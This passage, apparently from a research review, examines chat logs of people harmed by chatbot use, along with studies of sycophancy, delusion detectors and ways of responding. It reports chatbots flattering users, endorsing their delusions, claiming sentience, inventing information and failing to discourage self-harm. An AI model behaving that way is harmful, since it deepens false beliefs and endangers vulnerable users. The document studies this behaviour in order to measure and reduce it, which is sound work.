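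Of the people described here, Brooks is the closest to a case of a chatbot causing illness in someone with no earlier illness, though he may not have been ill at all. He rejects the suggestion that cannabis was to blame, saying he had smoked it for decades without psychological problems. But Pierre and colleagues point out that people in media reports may have had risk factors that only a careful clinical history would reveal. UCSF (2026) describes a new study with Stanford that may help explain how psychosis and chatbot use are linked. Even a complete chat log might not show whether the psychosis or the chatbot use came first, because a person's sleep and mood can change before they type anything unusual.

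## What the chat logs of affected users show

A chat log records who wrote each sentence and in what order, though it can't establish when a person's illness began. Researchers have used such logs to test a theory of how users and chatbots build a delusion together.

### The theory of mutual amplification

Dohnány and colleagues call the theory bidirectional belief amplification. A user states a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which makes the next reply more extreme too. The chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to play whatever role the conversation suggests both contribute to this cycle, as does the common human preference for information that fits what people already think.

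Dohnány and colleagues say that at its extreme the loop resembles folie à deux, or shared delusion. They claim only that the chatbot can play the part of a believer, not that it believes anything. They also call the result a "single-person echo chamber", where users get their own interpretations back in a distorted and amplified form. The two comparisons differ in where ideas can start. Either partner in a folie à deux can introduce an idea, while in a single-person echo chamber every idea comes from the user. Which comparison fits better depends on how much the chatbot adds, and a log can help establish that.

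Their simulation, in which two copies of GPT-4o-mini discussed a missed lunch, showed that such a loop can occur. The 300 conversations covered 30 pairings of a simulated user with a chatbot character, and another copy of the same model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Because the same model wrote and rated both sides of the conversations, logs from real users are a better test.

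### How the researchers labelled the messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

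The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as express a delusion or claim that the chatbot is sentient. There were too many messages to code by hand, so the team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A score of at least 7 counted as a match, or at least 9 for some codes.

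To check the model, three researchers independently labelled each of 560 messages. The model's label matched the majority's on 77.9% of them. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model's kappa was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the researchers.

Most of the model's mistakes were false matches. People rejected 116 of the 299 matches it found in this sample. It also missed some real cases, including 6 of the 25 that people found in the randomly chosen half of the sample. The percentages for the logs are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the size of the error varies by code.

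### How much of the chatbots' side was echo

The code closest to echo is the reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said to show that it has understood. The table lists this code and four related ones, with percentages averaged across the 19 participants. The last column shows how many of the model's matches people upheld.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Matches upheld by people |
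|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Claimed grand significance for the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | No matches in the sample |

Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often combined these behaviours, rephrasing and extending what the user had said and then telling them it was important. For example, one user mentioned a conversation about whether an AI that can't feel stillness could be sentient. The chatbot offered to explore the idea and called it "a huge potential angle" in AI research and philosophy. The researchers noticed this pattern by reading the logs and do not say how many messages followed it.

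The 36.3% figure for restatement is shaky. If people would uphold only a third of the matches throughout the logs, the true figure would be about 12%. But nine messages are too few to establish that share, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 70%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes classify messages more accurately than the raters. All three raters rejected one message that did seem to summarise the user's question. However, the raters agreed well with each other about summaries (kappa = 0.739), so the category did not simply confuse them.

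Claims of grand significance are even harder to count, because the raters barely agreed on what qualified. Their kappa was 0.167, and the three never unanimously identified such a claim in any sampled message.

The paper gives two overall figures for sycophancy, more than 80% of chatbot messages in the introduction and more than 70% in a chart caption. The chart averages across participants, so the higher figure may come from pooling all the messages, but the paper does not explain the difference. It also calls the reflective summary the most common sycophantic behaviour, although praise was much more common in its results.

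Even a perfect count of reflective summaries would miss some echoes and could include replies that are not echoes. The code excludes interpretations that add something new or go well beyond what the user said. It would therefore exclude the reply that told the worker about a handover, which was an echo but extended the suspicion. A reply that accurately restated the worker's suspicion and then gave three reasons to doubt it could still count as a reflective summary. The 36.3% therefore leaves out some of the replies most likely to mislead people and may include some of the most helpful.

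### Is that more than usual?

Moore and colleagues did not apply their codes to ordinary conversations, and they warn that many of the behaviours also occur when nobody is deluded. Restating what someone has said, for example, is a normal way to show understanding. If chatbots do this in a third of their messages to all users, its frequency in these logs is not specific to people who came to harm.

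The closest available comparison is for praise. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), people judged that 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to standard test questions contained excessive praise. The rate varied widely by subject. For GPT-5.4, it was 0% for economics questions and 49.6% for moral reasoning.

The logs are harder to interpret because a chatbot might flatter almost anyone on the subjects these users discussed. Around half of the 19 users discussed novel pseudoscientific theories, and around half discussed whether AI is sentient.

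Ordinary conversations also contain a good deal of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model rate their participants' conversations about everyday decisions for flattery and agreement with the user. On average, both ratings were on the sycophantic side across all 30 tasks. These ratings can't be converted into Moore and colleagues' percentages, so a proper base rate would require applying their codes, with the model they used, to the logs of people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm.

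### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, uses the same 19 users' logs to examine whether the chatbot's replies changed what the user went on to say, which message counts can't show. The study uses only the labels for whether a message endorsed a delusion, as 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots endorsed delusions more readily than the users, because a chatbot may write far more than the user, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, and a longer message has more room for a delusional statement.

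A delusional message can make later ones more likely by four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own. Mehta and colleagues estimate how strong the influence is on each path and how quickly it fades. For a chatbot's reply, the equation is:

log odds of endorsing a delusion = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *α* is the starting level without any influence from earlier messages. The other two terms are the influence of the user's earlier messages (*z*₁) and of the chatbot's own (*z*₂), each multiplied by its strength, *β*. The equation for the user's messages has the same form.

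Each *z* works like a leaky bucket. A delusional message adds 1 to it, and some of the contents drain away at every turn:

new *z* = e^(−*λ*) × (old *z* + number of new delusional messages)

The decay rate *λ* determines how fast the bucket drains. The bucket loses half its contents in ln 2 ÷ *λ* turns (the half-life), counting only the turns of the speaker being influenced. Every bucket starts each new conversation empty.

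The next table gives the estimates. The fourth column shows the effect of one delusional message on the next message along the path, calculated from the equation as *β* × e^(−*λ*).

| Path | Strength (*β*) | Half-life in turns | Effect on the next message | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
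| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages was by far the largest. For about a quarter of all messages, this influence raised the odds of a delusional reply at least sevenfold. Users' influence on their own later messages reached that level for only 2.8% of messages.

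Mehta and colleagues describe the user's influence on the chatbot as strong but short-lived. "Strong" needs some qualification, because the influence, estimated at 2.57, decays once before it reaches the next message, and most of it has gone by the time the chatbot replies. The remainder is about the same as the chatbot's effect on the user, and less than the effect of the chatbot's own previous reply. The estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, −3.16 to 8.31, includes zero, although the paper describes the influence on all four paths as significant.

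### One statement and three endorsements

An example shows why slow decay matters. Suppose a user makes only one delusional statement, and the chatbot endorses it in its next three replies and then stops. Before the user's statement, the average chatbot in the study had about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in any given reply.

| Reply | Does it endorse the delusion? | Odds multiplied by the user's statement | Odds multiplied by the chatbot's earlier replies | Chance of endorsement, according to the model |
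|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.8 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 2 | Yes | 1.1 | 2.6 | 19% |
| 3 | Yes | 1.0 | 5.3 | 30% |
| 4 | No | 1.0 | 9.2 | 42% |
| 5 | No | 1.0 | 5.4 | 30% |
| 6 | No | 1.0 | 3.6 | 22% |

By the fourth reply, the user's statement has almost no direct effect, but the chatbot's three earlier endorsements have multiplied the odds of a fourth by about nine. The effects accumulate because each endorsement comes before the effect of the last one has faded. If both sides endorsed the delusion in every message, the user's influence on the chatbot would level off at about 0.76 and the chatbot's influence on itself at about 4.0.

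Someone who has just stated a suspicion might realise that the chatbot is only agreeing with them. If the chatbot brings the suspicion up again after they have moved on to something else, the suspicion would look much more like the chatbot's own opinion. Yet the chatbot may only be repeating its earlier replies, the first of which repeated the user. Users should be especially prone to dependence neglect in this situation, though the study did not measure how independent the replies seemed.

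### Testing the feedback loop

To test whether the chatbot contributed to users' delusions or only echoed them, Mehta and colleagues fitted a one-way model without the path from chatbot to user. This model predicted the messages much less well, with the log-likelihood (a measure of fit in which higher is better) falling from −128,602 to −130,106. Doubling the difference gives a test statistic of 3,008, far beyond what chance would produce for the three parameters removed.

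Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's delusional replies help predict a user's next messages, even after accounting for the user's own earlier ones. Economists call this Granger causality, but it does not prove that the replies cause the messages. The researchers acknowledge this and note that an experiment that tried to make people deluded would be unethical.

A change of subject could produce the same pattern. Suppose a user who believes their chatbot is conscious spends the morning on a spreadsheet and the evening discussing consciousness. Delusional messages from both sides would cluster in the evening, so each side's would predict the other's even if the user's belief stayed the same all day. Controlling for each speaker's own earlier messages would remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

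The labels could also create a link between neighbouring messages. The labelling model was given the three previous messages and told to use them only to clarify the meaning, but a short message often has no meaning without them. If the chatbot says it has woken up and the user types "I knew it", the user's message is delusional only because of the one before. That label may be right, but if the model misinterprets the chatbot's message, it could misinterpret the user's as well. In the validation sample, about a third of the user messages that the model labelled delusional were not delusional according to the human majority.

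The researchers left out hidden messages in ChatGPT's exports, such as standing instructions, which can affect the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot has a standing instruction to speak as an awakened being, it will do so in reply after reply, and the equation will count this as the chatbot influencing itself.

### Nineteen unusual users and one dominant model

Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had appeared in news stories. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so delusions appear in every remaining log because of how the logs were selected. Two participants' logs contain almost half of the messages. Averaging across participants keeps these two from dominating the percentages, but it gives a log of 125 messages the same weight as one of 121,415.

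Where the model was known, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o and 12% from those with GPT-5. The logs also contained sycophancy and delusions from GPT-5, but not enough data to compare the two models.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models behave similarly, using 589 excerpts from 18 of the users' logs. They gave each model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then checked the replies for several kinds of delusional content, including claims of sentience. Such content appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and in 50.3% of the replies GPT-4o wrote when it answered the same messages again.

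The drop is unsurprising because the researchers chose the excerpts for their harmful replies, and a second attempt tends to be less extreme. For the same reason, the excerpts can't show how common such replies are, and 50.3% is the fairer comparison for newer models. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, scored 15.6%, while a version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Because so many of the logs come from GPT-4o, they exaggerate the problem for some later models but not all.

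*DelusionEval* also tests experimentally how conversation history affects a chatbot's replies, which the logs alone can't show. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 another 100 earlier messages from the same conversation, delusional content in its replies rose by about four percentage points, even after they adjusted for the amount in the chatbot's earlier messages. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy. A long history can therefore cause a model to produce more delusional replies, but no user read these replies, so the experiment can't show how they would have affected anyone's beliefs.

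### Whose idea did the users think it was?

The labels describe what people typed, which is not always what they believed. A user who is convinced of a delusional theory can ask for help with a cover letter, and that request will count as free of delusion. In role-play, a user can type delusional claims without believing them, although the codes are meant to exclude such messages.

The logs are even less informative about which ideas users took to be their own. A user who writes "my theory" may have forgotten that the chatbot suggested it, or may remember and feel that they have made it theirs. In one log, the user asked for astonishing insights and the chatbot produced a new framework for physics, which the two then developed together. In another, a user came to believe they had invented a way to see the future, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. These cases fit folie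 à deux better than an echo chamber for one, since the chatbot supplied some of the ideas. They are also cases to check for internalising errors, because the users went on to elaborate the chatbot's ideas.

The chatbots' wording might lead users who trust it to claim more than they contributed. One reply praised "the architectural shift you've just articulated", and another began "You've essentially outlined a system" before listing its parts. Such replies attribute the chatbot's version of an idea to the user. The resulting mistake would be the opposite of the externalising errors that Zindulka and colleagues found when a chatbot wrote up people's own ideas.

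Sometimes a chatbot's idea appears in the log as the user's. One user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations, revising it along the way. In Mehta and colleagues' model, influence resets with each conversation, so any effect the pasted text had would also count as the user's influence on the chatbot, even though the chatbot wrote the first version.

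The analysis also leaves out some of the user's choices. When someone asks ChatGPT to regenerate a reply, the export keeps both versions, but the researchers followed only one branch of each conversation. A user who rejected three sceptical replies and kept a fourth that agreed would appear to have got agreement straight away.

For most ideas, though, a log would be a good record of who introduced them. Researchers could show participants statements from their own conversations, ask who introduced each one, and check the answers against the log. They could then ask how much participants had counted the chatbot's agreement as evidence, which would separate memory errors from dependence neglect. Moore and colleagues interviewed many of the same participants for a separate study and report that their accounts corroborate the logs, but recalling what happened is much easier than recalling who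 first thought of an idea.

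## Signs a model could look for in a conversation

A chatbot has a record of who introduced each idea while the conversation is still going on, whereas a researcher with the chat log can check this only afterward. In principle, a model could use that record to detect when confidence in a belief exceeds what the evidence supports.

### Keeping a record of claims

One possible procedure follows from the difference between an echo and outside information. Before each reply, the model would:

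1. List the claims that the user's belief depends on.
2. Record who introduced each claim.
3. Record what new information has entered since then, and where it came from.
4. Compare that information with how sure the user sounds.

This is only a proposal, and none of the detectors described below works this way. The table applies it to the opening exchange about the manager.

| Message | Claims introduced | New information | Confidence expressed |
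|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, first | The manager cancelled two meetings and plans to dismiss them | The cancellations, reported by the worker | Moderate: they think so |
| Chatbot, first | The cancellations look like a pattern; managers often avoid people they are about to dismiss | Nothing about this manager | Cautious agreement |
| Worker, second | The manager asked for a project summary | The request, reported by the worker | None stated |
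| Chatbot, second | The summary may be for a handover | None | Agreement: the request "fits" |
| Worker, third | None | None | Doubt: they ask if they are imagining things |
| Chatbot, third | The concern is reasonable | None | Firm agreement, citing the handover |

The request for a summary is a new observation, so the worker has some reason to be slightly more confident after mentioning it. The worker adds no new observations after that, yet the third reply is the firmest. A model that kept this record could catch the problem before sending that reply.

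The worker never sounds more certain during the exchange. Their last message expresses doubt, and they express certainty only that evening, to a friend. A detector that relied on a rise in the user's confidence would miss this case, so the fourth step should also cover the chatbot's confidence.

It can also be hard to record who introduced a claim. A user might paste in an email from their manager, which is outside information even though it arrives in the user's message. They might also paste in something the chatbot wrote last week, which isn't outside information. The model would sometimes have to ask where pasted text came from.

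The model would also need the whole conversation. When Moore and colleagues labelled the logs of affected users, they gave their labelling model only the three preceding messages as context for each message. For the chatbot's third reply, that context would include the guess about a handover but not the message in which the worker first raised dismissal.

### Which signs researchers have measured

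Much of the evidence on other signs comes from those logs and from Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. In that study, models classified the conversations and then summarised groups of similar ones, so the researchers could describe patterns without reading individual chats.

| Sign | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| User grows more certain without new evidence | Most groups of Claude conversations with distorted beliefs escalated, but nobody compared certainty with evidence | Partly measured |
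| User cites the chatbot's words as proof | Appears in summaries of Claude conversations | Observed, not counted |
| "We discovered" replaces "I think" | Individual cases | Proposed |
| User keeps asking for reassurance | Forms its own group of Claude conversations | Observed |
| User explains away counterevidence | Moore and colleagues coded this only for the chatbot | Proposed |
| User withdraws from other people | For statements of loneliness, people upheld 9 of 10 matches | Partly measured |
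| User loses sleep | Case reports | Proposed |
| Chatbot praises the user more and more | People upheld 15 of 18 matches for praise, but nobody tested whether an increase predicts harm | Partly measured |
| Chatbot restates the user's ideas | People upheld 3 of 9 matches | Measured poorly |
| Chatbot claims to be sentient | People upheld 13 of 14 matches | Measured well |
| Chatbot is certain about things it can't know | A common way for Claude to distort beliefs, second only to sycophantic validation | Observed |

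A model could easily misread requests for reassurance. In one group of Claude conversations, users kept asking "are you sure?" about their health, relationships or religious worries, for anywhere from 10 to more than 200 exchanges. Claude's answers stayed the same, and it often pointed out the pattern. These users seem more anxious than deluded. Allan Brooks also asked for reassurance repeatedly, but his theory kept growing between requests. A model could detect that difference by tracking what a user claims, but not by only counting the requests.

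The word "we" is a weak sign by itself, because people also use it when a chatbot helps them write a report. A change from "I think" to "we discovered" within one conversation might be more informative. Messages sent late at night could be a sign of lost sleep, but the user might also work a night shift.

There are good reasons to watch the chatbot's messages most closely. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the chatbot's earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on whether delusional content continued. They were also somewhat easier to label, as most human raters agreed with 75% of the model's "delusional" labels for chatbot messages, compared with 67% for user messages. Checking the chatbot's replies also doesn't require judging anyone's mental health.

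The chatbot may not judge its own replies reliably late in a long conversation. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues measured how often chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts. The rate rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when they added 350 earlier messages. A model that has not taken part in the conversation might judge the replies better, though their experiment did not test one.

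### The DelusionScore study

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built a detector that scores each user message and passes the score to the chatbot. They began with Reddit posts from April 2019. One group consisted of 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in communities about paranoia, hearing voices, feeling unreal and similar experiences. A comparison group of 18,596 people came from communities about topics such as cooking and engineering. The researchers matched the groups on how much people posted, their style and their subjects.

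GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, simulated every user by imitating a person based on five of their posts. Each simulated user then talked to GPT-5 or to a small Llama or Qwen model for 34 alternating turns. The simulated users' language correlated more strongly with the imitated person's own posts (0.75 to 0.80) than with those of a random person from the same matched set (0.61 to 0.70).

DelusionScore estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a message is to be delusion-related. It comes from a simple classifier that Shimgekar and colleagues trained on Reddit posts from the two kinds of community. On posts held back for testing, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 93%. It caught 88% of the delusion-related posts, and 94% of its flags were correct.

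Simulated users from the first group scored 0.72 to 0.75 on average, compared with 0.37 or 0.38 for the others. The table shows how the scores changed per turn. The third column shows the changes when the chatbot's instructions included the score of the user's latest message and a direction to respond accordingly.

| Chatbot | Delusion-related group | Same group, chatbot given the score | Comparison group |
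|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| Llama | +0.018 | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Qwen | +0.020 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

In one conversation, a simulated user imagined running a café that felt "more real" than their life. When GPT-5 didn't have the user's score, it wrote that the café's name felt inevitable, and the score rose from 0.42 to 0.90. When it had the score, it pointed out that repetition can make an idea feel more certain than it is, and the score fell to 0.21.

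This shows that a chatbot's replies can change what another language model writes next, but not that the detector was needed. Shimgekar and colleagues did not test giving the chatbot a random score or the same warning every time. Either might have worked as well, since the words "delusion score" alone could make a model more cautious.

A serious limitation is that the users were simulated by GPT-5-nano, which has no belief about a café that could become firmer or weaker. It generates plausible continuations of the conversation, so its replies may agree with an encouraging chatbot, or become calmer with a cautious one, more readily than a person's would. Shimgekar and colleagues call the conversations "controlled stress tests" and make no clinical claims.

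The labels are another problem, because they record which community a post came from rather than whether its writer was deluded. People who feel detached from reality usually know it is only a feeling. One of the communities was for people who daydream excessively, and one theme in the conversations had keywords such as "scene", "story" and "character". When two annotators labelled 100 posts as delusional or not, they agreed with the community label on 80. On messages from the conversations, the classifier's score matched human judgement 76% of the time.

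Scores for single messages are also noisy. A simulated user from the comparison group began by remarking that somebody had got a fat paycheck, and this scored 0.45, higher than the 0.42 for the message about a life that felt more real than this one. In the café conversation, three successive messages scored 0.88, 0.48 and 0.81.

The rise is less certain than it looks in the table. In a check without matching, the first group's scores hardly changed with GPT-5 (−0.001 per turn) or Qwen (+0.004), and rose clearly only with Llama (+0.014). Matching kept all 1,166 people in that group, so it's unclear why their results differ so much without it.

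The paycheck conversation also shows that such a score can miss an unsupported guess that sounds ordinary. The user guessed that the money came from a deal, then that pricing had closed it, and then that the "clincher" was bundling products. GPT-5 agreed each time, although neither side knew anything about the person or the deal. The guess about bundling scored only 0.10 because it sounds like ordinary business talk. A record of claims would have flagged it. The worker's suspicion doesn't sound strange either.

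### Detectors tested on real conversations

Sharma and colleagues assessed Claude conversations in two main stages. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for how far they could distort the user's beliefs. "Severe" covers replies that confirm a delusion or invent information, and the model gave this rating to 0.076% of conversations.

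More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Rating a conversation "moderate" when people rated it "mild" would count as a success. The first stage also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through.

Some of the system's mistakes were obvious. For example, the researchers wanted to find users who treated Claude as their master, but the system also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master.

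One group of conversations closely resembles the worker's. Users asked whether they were being too paranoid about colleagues, Claude described the colleagues as toxic or manipulative, and some users resigned or cut off contact. The system rated this group "moderate", so it can detect workplace suspicions that aren't bizarre, but it can't determine whether the colleagues really were manipulative.

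The labelling model in Moore and colleagues' study was 77.9% accurate overall, but on messages drawn at random, people agreed with only 19 of its 49 matches (39%), even though every log came from someone with signs of delusion. Moore and colleagues advise using the model for broad statistics or to choose messages for people to read, and say that their codes can't separate delusional logs from ordinary ones.

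### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms, because the condition is rare. Sensitivity is the share of affected people that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people it leaves alone. The share of alarms that are right is:

(sensitivity × share affected) ÷ [sensitivity × share affected + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share affected)]

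OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 70 of every 100,000 users would be affected. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 56 of them, along with 999 of the 99,930 users who are not affected. Only 56 of its 1,055 alarms, or about 5%, would be right. Across 800 million weekly users, it would raise about 8 million false alarms.

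| Share affected | Specificity | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 99% | 5% |
| 0.07% | 99.9% | 36% |
| 1% | 99% | 45% |
| 10% | 99% | 90% |

The last two rows could describe higher-risk groups, such as patients in treatment for psychosis. DelusionScore's 94% looks impressive because the classifier's training and test posts came from a balanced collection. If only 0.07% of posts were delusion-related, at best about 3% of its flags would be correct.

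The 0.07% is itself uncertain, because small differences in measurement can change such a low figure significantly, as OpenAI warns.

Combining signs could help. An alarm from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 80 (80% ÷ 1%). If two independent signs were each that good, 82% of users who showed both would be affected. But signs in the same conversation are rarely independent. A chatbot that praises a theory will probably also call it important, and the user may then start to write "we discovered". A detector that treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would count some of the same evidence more than once, as the worker did.

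The base rate matters less for the record of claims, because the record is meant to detect unsupported agreement, not illness. Unsupported agreement is common, so a larger share of the alarms should be correct. A false alarm also does less harm if the only result is a more careful reply.

### Fiction, religion and new ideas

A detector that reads one message at a time can mistake fiction for delusion. Moore and colleagues told their labelling model to ignore stories and games, but people can move from fiction into delusion. One of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. The Claude study includes long role-plays about suicide and abuse whose personal meaning was unclear, and two users briefly mentioned real distress. A detector would therefore have to keep checking whether the user still treats the story as fiction.

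Researchers have to decide which religious beliefs count as delusions. Moore and colleagues exclude common religions and astrology from their definition of a delusion, but Shimgekar and colleagues list astrological beliefs among the themes of delusion-related language. Excluding only common beliefs protects members of large religions better than members of small ones. Using the record of claims avoids some of this difficulty, because a model can flag a chatbot's claim to have confirmed a person's divine mission without judging that person's faith.

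In one group of Claude conversations, users believed they had solved famous problems in mathematics or physics, and Claude used words such as "breakthrough" and "genius". But people do now make real discoveries with AI, so a speculative scientific topic is a poor sign on its own. A more useful sign is whether anything outside the conversation, such as an experiment or a proof checker, has tested the claim.

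Ordinary brainstorming produces many of the same signs, including praise, restatement and the use of "we". But someone brainstorming names for a shop may consider twenty and drop most of them, while in a delusional spiral one idea keeps gathering support. No study described here has tested whether a detector can use this difference.

### The cost of watching across conversations

A single conversation may be too short to show a belief growing stronger. A user might return every evening for a month, each time slightly more certain and mentioning fewer friends. To detect this, a company would have to link the conversations and store its conclusions about the user.

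Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time because of privacy restrictions, so they could seldom tell whether users later acted on Claude's advice. Moore and colleagues limited the excerpts released in *DelusionEval* to about 20 messages because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones.

A stored delusion score would be close to a medical record, but made by a company that is not the person's doctor. Shimgekar and colleagues say that users should know what a system infers about them and consent to it, and warn that advertisers could exploit people's vulnerabilities. If 5% of a detector's alarms are correct, 95% of the people it flags would have a record of a problem they don't have.

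A record of claims could be less intrusive because it would describe what supports an idea, not what is wrong with the user. The company could delete it at the end of the conversation, and the worker could ask to see it. But a model that started a new record every evening would have no record that the worker had already asked the same question twenty times. As a compromise, users could keep the record themselves and decide whether to bring it to the next conversation, although someone who trusts the chatbot completely may see no reason to.

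## How a model could respond, and what tests show

When the worker asked whether they were imagining things, the chatbot called the concern reasonable. There were at least six better ways to respond. None of the studies described here tested these responses on people whose beliefs a chatbot had already reinforced, so the evidence comes mostly from memory research, psychiatric practice and experiments on the models.

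### Saying whose idea it is

The chatbot could have answered, "You suggested that your manager might dismiss you, and I've mostly been repeating that back to you. The handover was my own guess." It would then have told the worker where each idea came from, which might keep them from later remembering the chatbot's idea as their own, or their own idea as the chatbot's. It would also have warned them not to count the restatement as evidence.

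Research on eyewitness memory suggests that people confuse sources less when they are made to think about them. In a 1989 experiment by Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson, people looked at a picture and then read a description that mentioned objects not in it. When the researchers asked only whether each object had been in the picture, people said yes to some of the objects that were only in the description. This effect disappeared when the researchers asked where people remembered each object from. People apparently knew the source but did not use that knowledge until the question required it.

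A chatbot could ask a similar question, such as "Which of these did you notice yourself, and which came from me?" But Lindsay and Johnson asked about sources during the memory test, whereas the worker would hear the chatbot's question weeks before telling the story to a friend, who probably wouldn't ask where the details came from.

The label also has to be accurate. The logs of affected users include replies that credited people with systems the chatbot had largely designed. A model that called every idea the user's own would repeat that mistake and encourage internalising errors. People would also probably stop reading the labels if every reply carried one.

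### Summarising without agreeing

A summary can acknowledge the worker's feelings and leave the question open: "You're afraid of losing your job, and the cancelled meetings have made that worse. I can't tell from what you've told me whether your manager plans to dismiss you." This addresses dependence neglect because the reply contains no agreement that the worker could count as outside confirmation.

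Clinicians who treat psychosis call this approach non-collusive empathy. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots respond this way by having a language model play 30 distressed characters in conversations with six chatbots. Each character had two versions, one with a delusion and one without. The characters' distress grew over 16 turns until they talked about harming themselves or others.

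With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the character's delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%. The smaller models could identify the character's distress when asked, but often did nothing about it if the character was deluded. In the last four turns, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, suggested outside help in 8.3% of its replies to deluded characters, compared with 37.2% of its replies to characters without a delusion.

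Accepting the character's premises was the problem specific to delusions. The longer a model had accepted a deluded character's premises, the less likely it was to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44), while for the other characters the correlation was weakly positive (0.26). Comforting replies were also associated with fewer suggestions of help, but to the same degree whether or not the character was deluded.

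Aquilina and colleagues then tried seven ways of improving the four weaker models' replies. One of these, having the model summarise the conversation before answering, lowered by 39% the odds that it would suggest help. It also seemed to make the models confirm delusions more often, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion in the model's own instructions. The user never saw these summaries, so the result doesn't show how a summary affects a person. It does suggest that a model's notes should use wording such as "the worker suspects a plan to dismiss them" rather than just "the plan to dismiss them".

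Only one method significantly reduced agreement with delusions. The model first assessed whether the user held delusional beliefs, then wrote itself advice on how to reply. But weaker models did the first step badly. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the others. Shimgekar and colleagues used a similar approach, giving a chatbot the user's DelusionScore.

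A reply that withholds agreement can be cold. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but scored higher for dismissing people's emotions (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2), although human raters agreed poorly on that measure. The characters' delusions concerned sentient AI, emotional dependence on AI and spiritual missions. None believed someone was plotting against them, which would have been closer to the worker's suspicion.

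### Asking what would count against the idea

The chatbot could also help the worker evaluate the belief by asking, "What would you expect to see if your manager were just busy? Have they cancelled meetings with anyone else?"

Metacognitive training, a group treatment for psychosis developed by Steffen Moritz and colleagues, teaches a similar habit. Participants work through puzzles and everyday scenes in which the obvious interpretation turns out to be wrong, and practise looking for more evidence before deciding. Trials have tended to find modest improvements in delusions. But a trained person leads the exercises, which mostly use neutral material. A chatbot that questions the worker's main worry is more confrontational, and nobody is there to notice how the worker reacts.

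Asking the worker a question may work better than listing innocent explanations. In the elaboration studies, people came to regard ideas as their own after improving them. If the worker comes up with the idea that the manager is busy, they should be more likely to remember it as their own, and perhaps to take it more seriously.

The chatbot needs the same habit, and prompting can help. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work on a version of Wason's number puzzle by proposing sequences to test their own guesses. The researchers tried two instructions psychologists had developed for people. One was to make the next sequence opposite to the last in some respect, and the other was to work out two complementary rules at once.

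| Models | No special instruction | Try opposites | Two rules at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reasoned at length before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answered straight away | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The percentages are averages of each model's success rate. The instructions clearly helped models that reasoned first, but the more complicated one seems to have confused models that didn't. The researchers also trained models to look for counterexamples without being told to, and the habit carried over to a different kind of puzzle. But these models were testing their own guesses, and looking for evidence against a user's belief may be harder for a model whose training rewarded agreement.

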